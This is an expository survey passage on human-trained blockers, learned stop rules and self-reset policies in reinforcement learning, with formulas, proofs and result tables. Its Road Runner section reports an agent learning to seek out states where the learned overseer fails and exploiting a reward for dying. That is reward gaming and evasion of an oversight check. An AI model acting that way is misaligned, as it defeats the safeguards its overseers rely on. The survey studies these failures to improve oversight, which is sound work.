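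In Road Runner, the player controls a bird chased by a coyote, and usually loses a life by touching the coyote. The Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 50, to 0.0001 per frame, but that is still about a thousand deaths in ten million frames.

### Why penalties alone did not prevent catastrophes

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents under the same human oversight, but afterwards only penalized them for catastrophes instead of blocking their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than all the reward an agent could collect in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The agents learned to cause fewer catastrophes, but in all three games the rate levelled off above zero.

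The researchers traced this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned because its training data no longer include it. Once the agent avoids the zone, its recent experience contains no visits there. Updates that improve its play elsewhere can also change what it does near the zone, until it enters and is penalized again.

To test this explanation, they switched off the blocked agent's learning, the randomness in its choices, or both, and counted how often it tried to enter the zone. The table shows attempts per episode.

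| How the agent chose | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choices raised the rate of attempts from 0.012 to 0.079, so random choices were not the main cause. Switching off learning reduced the rate. In an agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of choosing the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued. The Space Invaders comparison is less informative because the algorithm used there reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so it could not impose a large penalty.

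The Blocker's training is over, so it does not forget in this way. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described the problem and proposed a different remedy. They train a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability F(s) that a state s will soon lead to a catastrophe. The system stores the states that came before each catastrophe separately and draws half of the fear model's training examples from them, so these examples never become rare. It subtracts λF(s′) from the agent's learning target, where λ sets the strength of the fear.

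Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. But the fear model has to be trained on catastrophes that have actually happened, whereas an overseer can label an action as dangerous before the agent takes it.

### Distribution shift

The first Blocker for Road Runner worked well early in training and then failed. Agents often learn to exploit this game by dying at the right moment, which lets them repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on Level 2. The Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

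This is an example of distribution shift, in which a model is used on data that differs from its training data. The overseer had labelled the actions of an agent early in its training, but the Blocker was later applied to an agent with millions of frames of practice. Any stop rule trained on early behaviour faces this problem, because training is meant to change the agent's behaviour.

The shift did no harm in Pong because the edge of the zone stays in the same place however well the agent plays. Evans describes testing the Blocker on positions inside the zone, which the training data did not contain because the overseer had always kept the paddle out. The Blocker still blocked every downward move. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied, and a corner of the screen where the agent had never gone looked different from anything in the training data.

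The reward in Road Runner also made missed stops more frequent. The agent earned extra points by dying in the corner, so once the Blocker had failed to prevent such a death, the learning algorithm reinforced the behavior. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to fail. A low average error rate offers limited protection because the agent can learn to seek out the few situations where the Blocker is wrong.

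Distribution shift was probably not the only cause. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They did not collect new behaviour, so the overseer's mistakes must account for a good part of the failure.

### The cost of human labour

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time C that a person must spend overseeing the agent:

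C = t × N_all = t × ρ × N_cat

Here t is the time needed to judge one observation, and N_all is the number of observations to label. N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must label to find one catastrophic example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120, so C was 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

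The ratio ρ was low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 111 days without a break.

Oversight also takes a lot of human time when an agent is slow to reach the danger. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. They put the minimum time a person needs to judge a frame at 0.1 seconds.

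| Case | Time per label | Frames to label | Total time without breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained agent | 0.8 s | 19,920 | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the zone | 0.8 s | 12 million | 111 days |
| Montezuma's Revenge, fastest possible labelling | 0.1 s | 100 million | 116 days |
| Montezuma's Revenge, labelling at the Pong rate | 0.8 s | 100 million | 2.5 years |

Even 116 days of continuous work would take well over a year at 40 hours a week. An agent that learns faster does not always help, because it may stop causing catastrophes before the Blocker has enough examples of them. The formula also assumes that the overseer makes no mistakes. With one catastrophe per 100,000 frames and 0.8 seconds per frame, the overseer would see one about every 22 hours, and the Tempe crash showed how badly people watch for rare events.

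Training a Blocker can still save a lot of labour. In the conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) estimate that a person would have needed 125 hours to oversee all 5 million frames of Space Invaders, compared with the 4 hours they spent. At their stated rate of 40,000 frames in 4 hours, it would take 500 hours. The 125-hour estimate is consistent with that rate if the person judges one frame in four, since the agent held each action for four frames.

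Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human time required. Agents could seek out catastrophes early, which would lower ρ, or overseers could explain why they blocked an action, so that the Blocker needs fewer examples. The overseer could also return to label more examples as the agent's behaviour changes, or watch only when the agent is near an unfamiliar or dangerous area. The last option could save most of the hours, but the program that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of danger, which is as hard as building a reliable Blocker. They also suggest that an agent could learn a model of its environment and use it to predict catastrophes without causing them.

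### Looking ahead with a learned model

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a human-trained blocker with a learned model in two small grid worlds. The model predicted the next state and reward for each action. A planner used these predictions to compare random sequences of actions, then took the first action of the best sequence. A person blocked unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps before the blocker took over. After 200 episodes, a model-free agent, which does not plan with a model, learned from the planner's successful runs and then continued training.

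Unlike the Atari work, this study measured the blocker's errors directly. In Island Navigation, one of the grid worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. The table compares a blocker that learned from the planner's behaviour with one that learned from a model-free agent's. Missed stops are shown as a share of catastrophic actions. False stops are shown as a share of safe actions, estimated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Prakash and colleagues report.

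| Steps labelled | Planner: missed | Planner: false | Model-free: missed | Model-free: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 44% | 2% | 82% |
| 750 | 8% | 22% | 0% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 21% | 4% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |

Blockers trained on the planner's data made far fewer false stops, probably because the data covered a wider range of situations. But a low rate of missed stops in the test did not guarantee safety during training. With the 1,000-step blocker, the model-free agent still entered the water 157 times, compared with 188 times with no blocker. The combined system entered it 22 times with its blocker and 100 times without. Distribution shift would explain the difference between test and training results if the test actions came from the same early behaviour as the actions used to train the blocker. Blockers helped more in the other, simpler grid, where they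 cut catastrophes from 162 to 54 for the model-free agent and from 49 to 7 for the combined system.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) deals with catastrophes that nobody can prevent at the last moment. In its PuckWorld tasks, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step has to reach a target without touching a barrier. In one version, the puck can stop from top speed in one step. In the other, it can slow by only 0.002 per step and needs 13 steps to stop, so a blocker that judges only the next action will intervene too late.

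Their system therefore uses a learned model to predict where the current policy will take the agent over the next several steps. If a human-trained blocker rates any predicted step as too dangerous, a planner takes over and chooses a different action. Xu and colleagues compared this with a version of HIRL that used the same blocker but did not look ahead. HIRL worked for the puck that could stop at once, but not for the slow-braking puck, a robot arm or two tasks with a four-legged robot. The look-ahead system had almost no catastrophes in either puck task and fewer than HIRL in the others. All five tasks were simulations, and the system has to look far enough ahead for each task.

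Labelling took about 3 hours for the pucks and the arm and 5 hours for the four-legged robot, at about 0.1 seconds per label. To keep ρ low, the researchers withheld the penalty for catastrophes during this phase, so that the agent would not learn to avoid the obstacle, and sometimes started the agent near the obstacle. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would provoke dangerous attempts, and the overseer would have to catch them all. For physical robots, *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* instead trains a model to predict an operator's takeovers, and the 2026 paper penalises the policy for actions likely to cause one.

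With a good enough model, people can judge dangerous behaviour that never took place. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, asked 20 contractors to explore a simulated arena for a total of 160 hours while staying away from its edge. A network learned from these recordings to generate video of what would happen next. People then spent 10 hours rating generated clips, and a second network learned to predict their ratings. The agent used both networks to plan its actions.

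This method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell over 900 times even in the best case before it learned to avoid the edge. All the remaining falls were the contractors' own mistakes. The agent collected two of the arena's three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three. The method took 170 hours of human labour for one small arena. Rahtz and colleagues warn that it works less well when danger comes without warning, as when a robot drops a porcelain cup onto a stone floor.

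### Unfamiliar situations and false stops

A learned model can also fail on unfamiliar data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that an over-optimistic model may predict a harmless outcome for an unsafe action and so delay a needed intervention. The paper proposes making the safety system more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been wrong.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety system that treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous in themselves. Several networks predict what will happen next, and if they disagree too much, the system counts the situation as a failure to avoid. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. It failed in 41% of runs with no safety system, in 30% with one that avoided only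 recorded kinds of failure, and in 20% with one that also avoided unfamiliar situations.

With the extra caution, the system overrode 38% of actions, up from 7%, and 8% of runs ended with the task unfinished, up from 1%. The share of successful runs rose only from 68% to 72%.

Better training cannot remove every false stop if the blocker's input leaves out something important. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study systems that work from a compressed description of a camera image. They group similar descriptions and actions into cells and count the safe actions that share a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 150 out of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, a system that makes one decision per cell must block at least 15% of safe actions to avoid every recorded danger. This minimum depends on the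 description used. In a visual navigation task, a separate network trained only to recognise danger had the least overlap between safe and unsafe actions, blocked the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

Mootz and colleagues also use a statistical method, conformal calibration, to limit missed stops. It sets the blocking threshold from unsafe examples that the classifier has not trained on. To keep the chance of missing an unsafe action below δ, it needs at least 1/δ − 1 of these examples. Using all 120 catastrophic examples from Pong would give a limit of about 0.8% at best and leave none for training. A limit of 0.1% would require 999 examples, or about 37 hours of labelling at the rate of the Pong experiment. The limit holds only if later unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the examples. An agent that is still learning can violate that condition, as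 the one in Road Runner did.

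## Stop rules learned from demonstrations

The Atari Blocker learned from examples of dangerous actions, and a person had to catch each one. Ainsworth and colleagues instead build a stop rule from examples of the task done well. They record the states an expert passes through and end the episode when the learning agent enters any other state. The expert can be a person or an existing controller. The recordings only need to show states, so a video may be enough even if nobody logged the expert's actions.

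Stop rules learned from demonstrations are meant to speed up learning. A robot learning to cross a cluttered room may spend most of its early training in corners and side rooms that no sensible route passes through. Ending an episode when the robot enters these areas leaves more training time for the areas it needs to cross.

### The support set

The support set, written Ŝ, is the set of states in which the agent may continue. Ainsworth and colleagues turn the original task into a modified decision process with one extra rule, which applies at every step:

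- If the next state is in Ŝ, the agent moves there and receives the usual reward.
- If the next state is outside Ŝ, the episode ends, and the agent receives no reward for that step or any later one.

All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent has no incentive to trigger a stop, which it might have if rewards were negative. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a later paper on human e-stops, records stops as truncations instead.

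The framework covers both manual and automatic stops. A supervisor who presses a button whenever the robot hits furniture or wanders into another room implicitly defines a support set, while a learned trigger stores the set explicitly. The same mathematics applies to both if the supervisor always reacts to a given state in the same way, unlike a car passenger who gradually loses patience.

### Removing states the expert never visits

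In the proofs, H is the horizon, the largest number of steps in an episode. J(π) is the average undiscounted total reward that a policy π earns in an episode of the original task, and J_stop(π) is the same average with the stops active. π_e is the expert's policy, and π̂ is the best policy with the stops active.

Suppose that Ŝ contains every state the expert ever visits. Then π̂ is at least as good as the expert, for three reasons:

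1. Stops can only remove reward, because no reward is negative. Therefore J(π̂) ≥ J_stop(π̂).
2. With the stops active, π̂ is the best policy there is, so it does at least as well as the expert: J_stop(π̂) ≥ J_stop(π_e).
3. The expert never leaves Ŝ and so never triggers a stop: J_stop(π_e) = J(π_e).

Together these give J(π̂) ≥ J(π_e). The agent may beat the expert, because it can visit the expert's states in a better order. If the expert sometimes takes a long route to the door and sometimes a short one, the agent can always take the short one.

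### Removing states the expert sometimes visits

A designer may also remove states that the expert visits occasionally, either by mistake or to make the support set smaller. Let h(s) be the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode. The loss then has a simple upper limit:

J(π_e) − J(π̂) ≤ H × (sum of h(s) over all removed states)

The first two steps of the previous proof still hold, so the loss is at most J(π_e) − J_stop(π_e), the reward that the expert would lose because of the stops. The expert loses nothing in episodes where it stays inside Ŝ, and at most H in episodes where it leaves, since each of the H steps is worth at most 1. The loss is therefore at most H times the probability that the expert leaves Ŝ. That probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of visiting each removed state.

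If the horizon is 100 and the probabilities of the removed states add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

The real loss will usually be smaller than this bound. Suppose the expert takes a detour through ten removed states on 1% of its episodes. The detour is counted ten times in the sum, which comes to 0.1 and allows a loss of 10 points. But the loss cannot exceed 1 point, because only 1% of episodes are affected. The proof also assumes that every interrupted episode would have earned the maximum reward. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a sensible expert rarely visits states on low-reward paths, so the episodes the stops cut short tend to be the ones worth least.

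A second, more demanding version of the limit multiplies the share of time that the expert spends in removed states by H². With a horizon of 100, it guarantees a loss of at most 2 only if the expert spends no more than 0.02% of its time in those states. This version matters for robots whose states are continuous measurements, because the chance of visiting any exact state is zero.

### Faster learning and a lower ceiling

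Regret is the reward that an agent misses out on while it learns, compared with letting the expert act from the start. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits the regret over K episodes into two parts:

regret = K × [J(π_e) − J_stop(π̂)] + [K × J_stop(π̂) − reward collected]

The first part comes from the lower ceiling: even a perfect learner cannot do better than π̂ while the stops are active. The second part is the cost of learning, and it should shrink when there are fewer states to explore. (The published formula uses the value of π̂ without stops in the first part. That value can be higher, and the proof does not justify the substitution.)

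For the cost of learning, Ainsworth and colleagues rely on Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, whose limit on regret has two main terms. One grows with the square root of the number of states and the other with its square. Halving the number of states therefore cuts one term by 29% and the other by 75%. The squared term matters most early in training, and a later algorithm removed it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret limit of about

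√(S × A × H³ × K)

for S states and A actions, and showed that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of episodes needed to reach a given accuracy is then proportional to the number of states, so removing half of them halves the episodes.

These results describe the hardest task of a given size. On a particular task, removing states may help much more or hardly at all, for instance if an ordinary agent would quickly learn to avoid those states anyway. An anonymous conference reviewer of the paper by Ainsworth and colleagues similarly objected that the paper proves nothing about faster convergence, the method's main motivation.

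The regret from learning also grows with √K over K episodes, while the regret from a lower best achievable score grows in proportion to K. As an invented example, suppose that learning without stops loses 20√K points, that removing half the states reduces this loss to about 14.1√K, and that removing them also lowers the best achievable score by 0.1 points per episode.

| Episodes | Regret without stops | Learning cost with stops | Cost of lower ceiling | Total with stops |
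|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 283 | 40 | 323 |
| 3,400 | 1,166 | 825 | 340 | 1,165 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,414 | 1,000 | 2,414 |

The stops are a net benefit up to about 3,400 episodes and a net drawback after that. Ainsworth and colleagues accept this because they care more about good performance after limited training than about the long run. They also suggest training with stops first and then continuing in the full environment, or enlarging the support set gradually. Lifting the stops can't reduce the policy's expected reward, since no reward is negative. But the agent hasn't practiced acting outside Ŝ, which could be dangerous on a real robot.

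### The LearnedEStop algorithm

LearnedEStop builds the support set from recordings. It needs an expert, a number of demonstrations n, an allowance ξ and any reinforcement learning algorithm.

1. Let the expert perform the task n times, and record the states.
2. For each state, calculate ĥ(s), the fraction of demonstrations that include it. A demonstration counts once, however often the expert returned to the state.
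3. Remove as many states as possible while keeping the sum of their ĥ(s) values at or below ξ. The simplest way is to start with the least visited.
4. Change the environment so that entering a removed state ends the episode with no further reward.
5. Run the learning algorithm in the changed environment.

Suppose there are 100 demonstrations and the allowance is 0.02. The algorithm first removes every state that no demonstration reached, which uses none of the allowance. Two other states each appear in one demonstration, so removing both uses 0.01 + 0.01, the whole allowance. A state that appears in three demonstrations has to stay.

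The last two steps need very little programming. The training code only has to check whether each new state is in Ŝ and end the episode if it is not.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

With few demonstrations, ĥ(s) can be far from the true probability, and the algorithm may remove a state that the expert often needs. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the loss is at most (ξ + ε)H, where ε is the extra error from estimation, with a probability of at least

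1 − |S| e^(−2ε²n/|S|²)

where |S| is the number of states. To keep the chance of failure below δ, the designer needs

n ≥ |S|² ln(|S|/δ) / (2ε²)

For a grid of 64 squares, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 4,096 × 7.15 / 0.02, or about 1.5 million demonstrations. In the paper's grid experiment, about 10 were enough to build a very good support set.

Most of this difference comes from the proof, which divides the permitted error equally among the states. The estimate for every square therefore has to be accurate to within 0.1/64, or about 0.0016. The task requires far less accuracy, because the loss depends only on how often the expert leaves the support set.

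If the algorithm removes only states missing from every demonstration, a different argument gives a much lower number of demonstrations. A state the expert visits often is unlikely to be missing, and removing one it rarely visits does little harm. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this to bound how often an expert will enter a state absent from its demonstrations. Applied to whole episodes, the bound implies that the h(s) values of the missing states add up to at most 4|S|/(9n) on average. For 64 squares and the same error and failure probability, about 5,700 demonstrations are then enough.

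A designer can also test a finished support set on new demonstrations and measure the fraction that leave it. By a standard statistical inequality, 150 new demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence that the true fraction is at most 0.1 above the measured one, regardless of the number of states. The test doesn't guarantee a low fraction, but it shows whether the set needs to be larger.

| Approach | Demonstrations | Limit on the loss |
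|---|---|---|
| Estimate every state's probability accurately | About 1.5 million | (ξ + 0.1) × H |
| Remove only states that no demonstration reached | About 5,700 | 0.1 × H |
| Test a finished support set | 150 new ones | (measured rate + 0.1) × H |
| The grid experiment | About 10 | No guarantee |

### FrozenLake

Frozen Lake is a small grid game in which the agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. When the agent tries to move left, it goes left, up or down with equal probability. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and a discount factor of 0.99 favours short routes.

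Ainsworth and colleagues removed the standard game's hand-written rule that falling into a hole ends the episode. Instead, an agent in a hole has a 1% chance of getting out on each step, so a fall wastes about 100 steps. They wanted to test whether the learned stop rule could steer the agent away from places that are bad but do not end the episode. The change also lets a stop save more time than it could in the standard game.

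The first experiment removed more and more states, starting with those that the best policy visited least, and each time used value iteration to compute the best policy for the states that remained. Value iteration uses full knowledge of the game and involves no trial and error. Removing states made it much faster, partly because the work per round is proportional to the square of the number of states. The reward hardly changed at first, but it fell more sharply once the removals included squares that the agent needed to reach the goal.

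For the learning experiments, Ainsworth and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of the best policy and removed the least-visited half of the states. They then trained two standard algorithms, Q-learning and actor-critic, with and without the stops. Across about 100 trials (100 according to the plots, 96 according to the appendix), both algorithms learned much faster with stops, and their final performance was only slightly lower. The paper's abstract describes order-of-magnitude speedups.

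The expert did not have to be very good. Ainsworth and colleagues added noise to the best policy's estimates of the actions' values, and the support sets built from these poorer experts still allowed good policies. A clumsy expert on slippery ice visits many places, and the agent only needs the support set to contain a good route, since it does not have to copy the expert's choices.

The comparison gave the agent with stops one advantage, because it benefited from an expert's demonstrations and the ordinary agent had none. Reviewers asked Ainsworth and colleagues for a comparison with another method that used the same demonstrations, but the published paper does not include one. The paper therefore shows that demonstrations help when they define a stop rule, but not that this is the best way to use them.

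### The pendulum and HalfCheetah

Ainsworth and colleagues tested only Frozen Lake in the version the reviewers saw, and the area chair called the experiments "rather minimalistic". The published version adds two tasks with continuous states. The agent has to balance a pendulum in one and make a simulated two-dimensional animal run as fast as possible in the other, HalfCheetah.

An agent almost never returns to exactly the same angle and speed, so counting visits to individual states no longer works. Ainsworth and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each measurement during the expert's episodes, and ended the agent's episode when any measurement went outside its range. The support set is therefore a box. They trained the agent with DDPG, the algorithm also used to train the self-driving Twizy, and repeated each experiment with 48 random seeds.

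In both tasks, the agents with stops learned faster, and their results varied less between runs. The pendulum agent without stops began by spinning the pendulum as fast as it could and learned to balance it only much later, while the agent with stops quickly learned to keep the speed down. In HalfCheetah, many agents without stops flipped the cheetah onto its back and scooted along. They kept doing this because it earned some reward and small changes to the policy did not lead to running. The stops ended those episodes, and the agents trained with them performed clearly better at the end of training.

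A hand-written stop rule had produced a similar result in *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements such as backflips. The rule ended an episode when the character touched the ground in an undesirable way. Without it, some characters fell over and mimed the movement while lying on the ground.

In both of Ainsworth and colleagues' continuous tasks, the expert was the best of several policies they had already trained in the full environment. The results show that a good support set speeds up learning, but someone who had to train the expert first would save nothing on a single task. The method makes more sense when a person can demonstrate the task or an adequate controller already exists.

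A box can also include many combinations the expert never visited. Suppose the expert's pendulum leans up to 10 degrees either way and moves quickly only when swinging back towards the centre. The box then also includes a pendulum that leans 10 degrees to the right and is falling quickly to the right, which may be impossible to save. Ainsworth and colleagues expect better results from a more careful estimate of which states the expert visits. They suggest anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and flag anything unusual.

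### Stops that depend on time or on the number of visits

A fixed support set cannot prevent an agent from doing nothing. The robot in the cluttered room starts in a state that the expert also visited, so it can stay there for the whole episode without triggering a stop.

Ainsworth and colleagues describe two possible solutions, which they did not test. The first is a separate support set for each time step. The starting position is in the set for step 0 but not in the set for step 5, so a robot that stays put soon triggers a stop. But 64 states and 100 steps require 6,400 entries instead of 64, and each set is based on less data. Ten demonstrations provide 1,000 recorded states in total, but only ten for any one step. This method can also stop a robot for reaching the door sooner than the expert did in any demonstration.

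The second solution ends the episode when the agent has visited a state more times than the number of time steps at which the expert might be there. For example, if the expert is at the starting position only at step 0, the robot may be there only once. This rule permits faster routes, and the best policy under it is still at least as good as the expert. But the stop depends on the agent's history, as it did for the car passenger, so the agent needs the visit counts as part of its state. The number of possible combinations of counts is enormous, which could cancel the benefit of exploring fewer places.

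Stop rules that follow a timetable have since become common in training humanoid robots to copy a recorded movement. They compare the robot at each moment with the same moment in the recording. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) gives typical limits: the episode ends if the pelvis is more than 0.25 m from its recorded position, if the height of the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist differs from the recording by more than 0.25 m, or if the body's tilt differs by more than about 47 degrees. The timetable does no harm in this task because the robot is meant to match the recording's timing, so moving early is an error.

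The best limits can change during training. *ASAP* (2025) starts with a tolerance of 1.5 m so that the robot can first learn to keep its balance, then tightens it. Ainsworth and colleagues instead suggest loosening the limits by growing the support set. The difference makes sense because the *ASAP* robot is meant to eventually match the recording, while their agent uses the expert only as a guide to where reward might be.

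A strict rule also prevents a robot from learning to recover, since the episode ends as soon as the robot makes a serious mistake. *Stubborn* (2026) therefore ends the episode only with a certain probability on each step outside the limits. At 2% per step, for example, the robot would have about 50 steps on average to get back. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) ends a recovering robot's episode only after 3 continuous seconds of bad tracking.

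Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used physical robot arms to test a moving zone that follows a single demonstration. When the arm strays too far, a takeover moves it back without ending the episode. In a plug-insertion task, a limit of 2 cm worked better than 0.5 cm, which interrupted the arm too often for it to explore, or 4 cm, which gave too little guidance.

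Liu and colleagues' results also support lifting the rule once the agent is competent. When the takeovers continued throughout training on a drawer-opening task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. In the main experiments, they turned the takeovers off after the first successful episode with fewer than ten interventions. The plug policy eventually took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

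### Good states that the expert never reached

The guarantee compares the agent only with the expert. If the expert always walks around a table and the best route goes under it, the support set excludes that route, and the agent cannot find it while the stops are active. A reviewer of the paper by Ainsworth and colleagues asked about a similar case, in which the demonstrations lead to a poor final state and the stops block the way to a better one. The theorem still holds in such a case, but its guarantee is very weak.

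*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an extreme example, a continuous version of Frozen Lake with a 36 × 36 map where a third of the squares are holes that end the episode. The expert follows the shortest path, which passes very close to the holes, without accounting for the slippery ice. The expert never reaches the goal, which is the only source of reward. A strict stop rule built from this expert's states would exclude the goal, so every policy would earn zero, and the guarantee would still hold because the expert also earns zero.

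The expert's route was still useful. An agent that received softer guidance, and could deviate from the expert where the expert failed, reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes, compared with between 0% and 28% for three other ways of using the same expert. A strict boundary is therefore risky when the expert may be poor, at least if it stays in place throughout training.

### Speed is not safety

Ainsworth and colleagues measured reward and learning speed but did not count collisions, falls or other harm. No person pressed a stop button in any of their experiments. A rule that speeds up learning may also prevent accidents, but their results cannot show how many.

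Their theory treats a false stop as worse than a missed one. A false stop in a state that the expert needs lowers the maximum reward the agent can reach, while a missed stop only lengthens training by letting the agent explore a useless state for longer. For someone standing next to a robot, the missed stop is usually the more serious error. A designer who wants safety would have to give missed stops more weight, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Blocker.

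The rule ends the episode when the agent enters a state outside Ŝ, so in Frozen Lake the agent is already in the hole when it is stopped. This is harmless in a game, but a physical robot would need a margin around each danger wide enough for it to come to a halt. The expert's recordings do not necessarily provide that margin. If the expert walks along the edge of a platform, the edge belongs to the support set, and the agent may stand there and choose to step off. Ainsworth and colleagues mention support sets made of state-action pairs, which could exclude that step but require recordings of the expert's actions.

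Early stops also increase the number of resets. If they shorten the average episode from 100 steps to 10, the robot needs ten times as many resets for the same amount of experience. The experiments measured training in steps, so the results do not reflect the extra resets, which could add a lot of work if someone has to reset a physical robot by hand.

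## Robots that abort their own trials

A robot learns nothing while it waits for someone to reset it. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had the agent learn to do most of the resetting itself. One policy attempts the task, and a second returns the robot and its surroundings to their starting state. The system also uses the second policy to decide when to stop, aborting the trial before the robot takes an action that this policy probably couldn't undo.

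### One policy for the task, another for the way back

The forward policy receives the ordinary task reward, while the reset policy receives more reward the closer it brings everything to the starting state. For example, if a robot arm has to push a puck to a target, the reset reward depends on how far the puck is from its starting position.

Each policy has its own critic, as in the DDPG algorithm that trained the Twizy. The reset critic estimates Q_reset(s, a), the discounted reward that the reset policy would collect if it took over after action a in state s. This value should be low for a push that sends the puck off the table, since no policy can get it back. Training repeats these steps:

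1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. If Q_reset(s, a) is below a threshold, Q_min, the system discards the action and switches to the reset policy. This is an early abort. Otherwise the robot carries out the action and the forward policy learns from the result.
3. The forward policy continues until an abort or a time limit.
4. The reset policy acts for a fixed number of steps and learns from them.
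5. If the last N reset attempts have all failed to reach an acceptable starting state, the system calls for a hard reset, which needs a person or an outside mechanism.

The forward policy receives no penalty for an abort and learns only from actions that the robot carries out, so it may keep proposing the same dangerous push. Unlike a support set taken from demonstrations, the permitted region grows during training as the reset policy learns to return from more places. The rule does not check progress on the task, and *UniIntervene* (2026) points out that a robot that can still get back to the start may be making none.

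### Several estimates and one threshold

A single critic can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore usually trained 20 critics with different random starting weights, which tend to disagree more where they have less data. The system can abort if any critic's estimate is below the threshold (the pessimistic rule), if the average estimate is below it (the realist rule), or only if all the estimates are below it (the optimistic rule).

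Suppose the reset policy earns 1 for returning the puck and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, each critic's value is then an estimate of the probability of a successful return. The table uses five critics, invented values and a threshold of 0.4.

| Where the push would leave the puck | Five estimates | Average | Pessimistic | Realist | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm from the edge | 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.92 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
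| 3 cm from the edge | 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.56 | Abort | Continue | Continue |
| 1 cm from the edge | 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.26 | Abort | Abort | Continue |
| Over the edge | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.08 | Abort | Abort | Abort |

If the designer raises the threshold to 0.6, the realist rule also aborts at 3 cm, so a robot whose target is there cannot finish the task until its reset policy improves. With a threshold of 0.2, the realist rule allows the push to 1 cm, although the average estimate of the puck's chance of coming back is only about one in four.

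In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. Only the optimistic rule explored efficiently there, and the other two failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. In simulated robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but having several critics mattered a lot. With only one critic, the puck-pushing robot failed to learn its task and still needed many hard resets.

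### Hard resets and task reward

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks. Two of them, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg in a hole, were fully reversible. In the other three, an arm could push a puck out of reach, and two running robots, a "cheetah" and a "walker", could go over a cliff. A robot that got stuck needed a hard reset to continue.

For comparison, the standard method used a hard reset after every episode. Values in the puck and cliff tasks ranged from 0 to 100, and the usual threshold was 10.

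| Task | Change | Hard resets | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | Reset policy and aborts instead of the standard method | Half as many | Equal in the end, after somewhat slower learning |
| Cheetah | Reset policy and aborts instead of the standard method | About a tenth as many | Substantially higher |
| Puck | Threshold raised to 80 | 33% fewer | Nearly the same |
| Puck | Four reset attempts allowed instead of one | 60% fewer | Less than 25% lower |
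| Cheetah | More reset attempts allowed | Almost none | Unchanged |

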